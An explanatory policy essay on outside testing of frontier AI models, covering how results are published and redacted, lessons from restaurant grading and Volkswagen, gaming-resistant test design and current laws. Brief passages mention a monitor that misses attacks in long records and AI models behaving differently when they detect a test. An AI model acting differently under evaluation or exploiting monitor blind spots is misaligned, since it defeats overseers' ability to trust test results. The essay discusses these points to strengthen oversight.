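If test questions are secret, the public can't judge whether they are any good. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's testing centre, calls for safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable. A tester could meet much of this demand by publishing its methods and a few sample questions at the start, and the rest of the questions once it stops using them. It might never be safe to publish all the questions from tests about weapons.

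### From silence to a full report

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for publication, each of which leaves the developer some way to mislead.

| What readers get | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Hide a bad result completely |
| A statement that a review took place | Advertise the evaluator's name whatever the evaluator found |
| A summary | Rely on readers being unable to check it |
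| A detailed report | Remove evidence by calling it confidential |

Developers still often stay silent about their test results. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing their models' break-ins during testing, but notes that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

The paper recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, covering their evidence, its limits and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet followed. The developer would then publish its plan for responding.

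A public register could make it harder to hide a test. The evaluator would enter the model, the test and the expected publication date before starting. In METR's early-2026 exercise, companies could withdraw silently. With a register, everyone would see an entry without a result if a developer withdrew.

### Redacting secrets without redacting bad news

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI has already accepted terms with the same limit. The limit is hard to apply when a passage is both sensitive and unfavourable.

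Suppose an evaluator tries 100 attacks on a developer's monitor, and the monitor misses 40 because it skips the middle of long records. An attacker who learned the reason could use it to hide. The number of misses is embarrassing but would help an attacker very little. A good rule would let the developer withhold the reason until it fixes the flaw, but not the number of misses.

A rule that worked this way would need several parts:

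- The developer and evaluator agree before the test on the kinds of information that count as confidential.
- The developer gives a reason for each cut, and the evaluator replaces the passage with a more general statement where it can.
- The evaluator's conclusions stay in, and it tells readers whether a cut affects them.
- Each cut has an expiry date, which the developer has to justify extending.
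- Somebody independent of both reads the full report and settles disputes.

Agreeing before the test on which categories of information can be withheld from the published report helps because neither the developer nor the evaluator yet knows whether the results will be flattering. If they decide in advance that the size of a training run is confidential, readers can't infer anything about the model's performance from its removal. A developer that proposes a new category after reading the draft needs to justify it more fully, because by then it knows the results.

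Some findings are trade secrets. A figure for how much AI speeds up a company's research could help rivals, but the public also needs it to judge the risk. The evaluator could publish a broad range, or say only whether the figure exceeds a warning threshold the company set earlier.

Readers would then have a conclusion but little of the evidence for it, as they did after Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment. Showing the withheld material to another party can reduce this problem. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would contribute a statement to the public report. Brundage and colleagues would send unredacted reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. A regulator is a better check than a board, which has its own reasons to protect the company's reputation. But developers will resist sending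 reports to regulators more, because a regulator can use them against the company.

Developers also need a chance to correct mistakes in the evaluation. An evaluator can fix a factual error and still refuse to change a judgement, and it could print the developer's objection beside its own conclusion. The evaluator should publish on a fixed date even if the two still disagree, because otherwise the developer could delay the results until after the launch by continuing to argue.

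### What posting did in Los Angeles

Even a complete report has no effect if nobody reads it. A simple rating may reach more people, and Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are one of the best-known tests of this idea.

The county had long inspected restaurants. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave every restaurant a card for its window. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. Each city in the county decided whether to make posting compulsory, and many took months to do so. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* could therefore compare compulsory with voluntary posting at 13,544 restaurants.

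Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where posting was compulsory and by 3.9% where it was voluntary. The small difference might mean that voluntary posting works nearly as well, or that restaurants were preparing for compulsory posting. Jin and Leslie don't consider it strong evidence either way.

Demand changed more clearly. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. When restaurants had to post their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. For the average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

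Restaurants with an A gained less under voluntary posting, with a 3.3% rise in revenue, and those with a B or C didn't do clearly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers thought a restaurant without a card was still waiting for an inspection. Restaurants with a B could therefore hide it with little penalty, much as restaurants could stay silent in Maricopa County's voluntary scheme.

### Did fewer people get sick?

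Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory posting reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, which became their most influential finding. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% estimate in 61% of the debates it identified.

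Ho and colleagues reproduced the result from the original years, 1995 to 1999, and then collected data going back to 1983. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the cards arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling by then. When the researchers applied the original method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect".

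In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the drop was pronounced only compared with the centre and north of the state, and was statistically insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but hygiene would have had to improve almost as much in places without the cards. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) ask in the title of their response whether grading in Los Angeles could have had this effect at once across all of Southern California.

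The 20% figure is therefore too weak to rely on. The findings about scores and revenue are more reliable, since Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine or question them. They also didn't show that grades have no effect on health. They found that better methods would struggle to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most admissions.

Some evidence from New York supports the other side. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg. After grading began, salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. Other changes in the city could have contributed to the decline.

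AI regulators would face a worse form of the same statistical problem. Catastrophes are rare, so years without one would be weak evidence that a testing regime worked. Regulators would have to judge it by more immediate measures, such as whether independent repeat tests find fewer flaws.

### Too many scores of exactly 90

Before the cards, the distribution of inspection scores in Los Angeles was smooth. Afterwards, it had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and a smaller one at 80. Some restaurants may have stopped improving once they reached a cutoff, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. Some of the rise in scores was therefore probably due to leniency.

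Restaurant grades in Las Vegas provide a cleaner test. A restaurant earned an A with 10 demerits or fewer. Serious violations counted for 3 or 5 demerits. Minor ones counted for 1 until the end of 2012 and for none after that, though inspectors still had to record them. *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) uses this change to compare what inspectors recorded before and after minor violations stopped affecting the grade.

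Under the old rule, a restaurant with exactly 10 demerits for serious violations would lose its A if the inspector recorded a single minor one. Makofske estimates that inspectors left out 90% of minor violations in such cases, and almost 40% when serious violations came to between 8 and 10 demerits. Inspectors could have done this out of kindness, without a bribe, to spare the restaurant a fine and a B grade.

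Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found further problems with grading. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so customers learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a good score didn't meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. The city also moved inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes about grades.

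AI evaluators could face similar pressure at a threshold. If a score of 50% on a weapons test would require expensive new safeguards, both the developer and a sympathetic tester might prefer 49%. Regulators could look for a suspicious number of results just below the threshold, but there are so few frontier models that a pattern would take years to appear. For restaurants, Makofske recommends publishing the numerical score beside the letter grade. Publishing the scores of AI evaluations would likewise show readers which passes were narrow.

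### Volkswagen: passing the test and failing on the road

A company can rig a compulsory test so that it measures something different from what customers get. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as one of their warnings for AI because it deliberately manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars.

Every new car model had to pass a laboratory test. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with this software worldwide.

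Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some of the cars, but regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, only after American regulators had made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels for sale without a proper explanation.

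An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a more cautious version of its model than the one it sells, or by recognising a tester's account and applying stricter filters to it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody designed them to.

A developer can get a misleading pass without cheating. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes how developers "teach to the test" by aiming for better results on known evaluations or training on similar data. A developer who does this in good faith might still end up with a model that blocks the attacks in the test and few others.

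### Tests that are harder to game

Testers can limit the effect of leaks by changing the questions. If a fixed test of 200 questions leaks, a model can learn every answer. If the tester draws 200 questions at random from a secret pool of 2,000 and 200 of the pool leak, only about 20 of the leaked questions will be on the test, so the leak can raise the model's score by at most about 10 percentage points. Draws may vary in difficulty, so rival models should get the same one. Changing the questions protects less against teaching to the test, because a developer can still train for the style of question. To catch that, the tester also has to vary the type of task.

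Checks after release would catch a developer that sells a different model from the one it submitted. The tester could repeat some of its questions through ordinary anonymous accounts and investigate any drop in scores too large to be chance. The West Virginia researchers did something similar with cars, and since 2017 the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more generally for ongoing evaluation of AI over one-off tests. Models used only inside the company need a different check, such as giving an evaluator the right to inspect a random sample of real records without notice.

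Publishing ranges instead of single ranks would reduce the reward for gaming a comparison. According to Future Ethics's summary of a report by the US standards agency NIST, evaluators often confuse a model's score on particular questions with its accuracy on such questions in general. Suppose four models score 84%, 82%, 81% and 75% on 500 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the gaps between the top three are small enough to be chance, so an accurate table would place each of those three between first and third, and the last model fourth.

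Ranges could also make leaders more willing to take part. Suppose 80% of the leader's possible wins and losses would be too close to call, and a tie neither helps nor harms it. The average gain from winning then falls from 2 to 0.4, and the average loss from 10 to 2. If refusing still leaves it 1 worse off, the leader needs a 42% chance of winning to take part, down from 75%.

A safety test still needs a pass mark, but the regulator could require the whole range of plausible results to be above it. Suppose a model's safeguards must stop 90% of attacks, and they stop 92% of the 200 that the tester tries. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 96%, so the model doesn't pass yet. If the tester tries 1,000 attacks and the safeguards still stop 92%, the range narrows to 90.3% to 93.7%, and the model passes. Under this rule, a developer with good safeguards would have a reason to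 ask for more testing.

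## What current rules require and what they leave to the developer

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who had just launched an AI auditing nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that "no one" was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts. By December 2026 this was only slightly less true. The European Commission can now demand access to a model and test it, and Chinese regulators test chatbots before the public can use them. Most other rules only require a developer to make disclosures or promises about outside testing.

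### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks they find, but they can do all of this in-house.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check whether a developer has complied with the Act, if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission sets the deadline for access and can ask for the source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market.

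A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but the proposal did not change the August date for general-purpose models. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

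The fine is large, but it may not always be enough to make a developer take a test. In an earlier example, a developer sure of failing a test would lose $200 million from a delayed launch. If its turnover were $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. Taking the test would then be the better choice only if the Commission had at least a two-in-three chance of collecting the full amount. The power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

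But the Commission has to decide to use these powers, and the Act doesn't require it to test every new model. A developer could release several models in a row without an evaluation by anyone it hadn't invited. The Act also doesn't require anyone to publish evaluation results, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

#### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter comes closer than the Act to requiring routine outside testing. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their systemic-risk models, with two exceptions.

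One exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier model that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model can score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. A flagship model that advances the frontier would rarely meet this condition, so the exception is least useful to the leading developers.

The other exception is for a signatory that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. This could become a loophole, because there are few evaluators and the signatory judges who is qualified, although it must explain itself to the Commission's AI Office.

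Signatories choose their own evaluators, but they must explain the choice to the AI Office and send it any reports the evaluators have written, subject to confidentiality. After release, they must give some outsiders free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against outsiders who test in good faith, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The public is entitled to much less, because signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information.

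The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The companies with the strongest reputations therefore accepted the outside testing terms while several weaker rivals did not, which is the opposite of what the avoidance hypothesis predicts. But Meta was also fighting EU technology rules more generally, so its refusal may have had little to do with testing.

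### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended more transparency and third-party evaluation without endorsing any particular bill.

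The law that followed, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and does not require audits. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model above the threshold, it must also summarise its risk assessments and report how much outside evaluators were involved.

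A developer can comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved, but customers can then read about an omission they might otherwise have overlooked. The developer also has some freedom in describing the "extent" of an evaluator's work, much as business schools ranked 20th were free to describe themselves as "top 20".

SB 53 can also make outside testing compulsory in one indirect way. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, so if it promises to use outside evaluators, the state can penalise it for not doing so. The developer can avoid this by promising little, or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

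Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the type of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This is one of the few rules that clearly cover models before release, though developers write the summaries themselves and the public doesn't see them.

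Each violation can cost up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company these duties cover and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The compute threshold is another weakness, because a developer that reaches the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations does not have to produce such a report on that model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's law, including the duty to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report, New York and Illinois were both considering bills requiring yearly third-party audits. New York dropped the requirement before passing its law, but Illinois kept it.

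### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

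- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives all of their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their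 work.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. This could work well if the auditors help find gaps in the standards, but an auditor that helps write a company's standards will later be checking its own work.

#### Who picks the auditor, and who sees the report

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor. It must "partner with" one, and nobody else has a part in the choice, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The audits examine whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't necessarily involve testing a model. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system runs every day without finding out how many attacks it misses.

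Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly complains that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

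The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord doesn't commit the company to publishing any of it. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The deadline still makes refusal more embarrassing, because there are only six companies and journalists can easily ask each one on 1 January who its auditor is. It changes little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already announced agreements with outside evaluators. It could matter more for SpaceX, because xAI scored lowest on transparency among the seven developers compared earlier.

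Signing the accord is weak evidence that a company welcomes tests it does not control. Signatories can choose their own auditors, so a company that wanted to avoid a rigorous test could still sign. The leader in the earlier examples, for instance, would refuse a strict auditor but accept a lenient one.

### Voluntary testing by governments

The US government also tests models under voluntary arrangements. In August 2024 the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Developers that take part agree to government testing, but it isn't clear what else they agree to under the current testing framework.

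The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out, and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

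Some secrecy would be reasonable, since details of hacking or weapons tests could help attackers. But disclosing which developers take part, how long the government has with each model and whether a developer can withdraw would reveal nothing about the tests. Until those terms are public, a developer's participation is poor evidence of how much control it has given up. The government is withholding the documents, so we can't tell from the refusal whether developers wanted them kept secret.

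The UK AI Security Institute has published much more about its work, but it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. It can't set a deadline for access or insist on publishing a result. In July 2024 the British government announced plans to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on voluntary access. A White House request was therefore enough to keep new models from it in September 2026.

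### China and South Korea

China has the clearest example of compulsory testing before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a category that covers most chatbots. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, but the internet regulator's officials also test the model before they approve it.

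A 2024 technical document from a Chinese standards committee gives an idea of the tests. It calls for the company to write at least 2,000 questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The company knows every question in advance, so it could easily train its model to pass, but the officials' own checks are harder to prepare for.

These tests mainly look for content that the government forbids, along with problems such as discrimination and privacy violations. They reveal little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. They apply only to services offered to the public, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without running them. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not normally the test results.

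China's rules show that a government can make testing a condition of release without stopping its companies from launching many models. But the tests there serve political control as well as safety, and developers have little chance to challenge the officials who run them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected violations, but the law doesn't require an outside test. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a leading developer, so compliance depends on the ministry's orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry.

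### Which choices developers keep

The table shows how much each rule limits the five choices. "Left" means the developer decides, "limited" means the rule restricts the decision or gives someone else a say, and "removed" means someone else decides.

| Rule | Whether outsiders test | Who tests | Access and timing | Rivals and benchmarks | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary duties | Left | Left | Left | Limited | Left |
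| EU AI Act, when the Commission evaluates | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Limited |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| California's SB 53 | Left | Left | Left | Left | Limited |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Left | Left | Left | Left | Limited |
| White House accord | Limited | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| US voluntary testing | Left | Limited | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
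| UK AI Security Institute | Left | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| China's rules for public services | Removed | Removed | Removed | Limited | Left |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |

Developers most often keep the first choice. In six of the ten rows, the choice is entirely theirs, and in two more they face only a voluntary commitment. Illinois's yearly audit requirement also removes this choice, but only for checks of compliance with the law, not for tests of a model.

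American states concentrate on publication, which a legislature can require without technical expertise. The accord deals only with whether there is an auditor. Access and timing get the least attention outside the EU and China, even though a tester given two days and a filtered model may find nothing. A company could comply with every American rule in the table by hiring a friendly auditor, giving it a narrow task and publishing a short summary of its own risk assessment.

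None of the rules requires a developer to be tested beside a competitor, or a government to publish such a comparison. The "rivals and benchmarks" column shows some limits on developers, because a government tester chooses its own tests or because the EU requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. Whether to be compared with competitors is the choice that matters most to a company protecting its rank, but lawmakers have mostly ignored it. They may have good reason, since these laws are about danger and buyers can compare released models without the state's help.

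No rule completely removes the developer's control over publication either. Even when the Commission carries out the evaluation, customers may never see the findings. Governments seem more willing to demand information for themselves than to make companies publish it. A developer worried about its status would find confidential reporting much easier to accept, because it does little harm to the developer's reputation unless an official acts on the report or somebody leaks it.

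There is also less binding law than the table suggests. The accord and both countries' voluntary testing depend on companies continuing to cooperate, and the code binds only those that sign it. The row that takes the most choices away from developers describes a power that the Commission has had for four months and might rarely use.

### Bills that would take away a choice

Two bills in the US Congress would remove choices that current American rules leave to developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to AI Frontiers, licensed verifiers would report to federal overseers. The largest developers could therefore no longer avoid an audit or keep its findings inside the company, though they would typically still choose the verifier.

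The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers couldn't release a model without taking part. They would have to hand over source code, training data and the model's weights on request. Developers would no longer choose whether to be tested or by whom, and they would lose most of their control over access. The bill would do less to get results published, because some of the testing would be classified.

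The bill's penalty starts at $1 million for each day of violation, far less than the roughly $7 million a day that a delayed launch costs in the earlier example. The bill would therefore have to rely mainly on the ban on release to make developers comply.

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, so their sponsors would probably have to start again in the new one.
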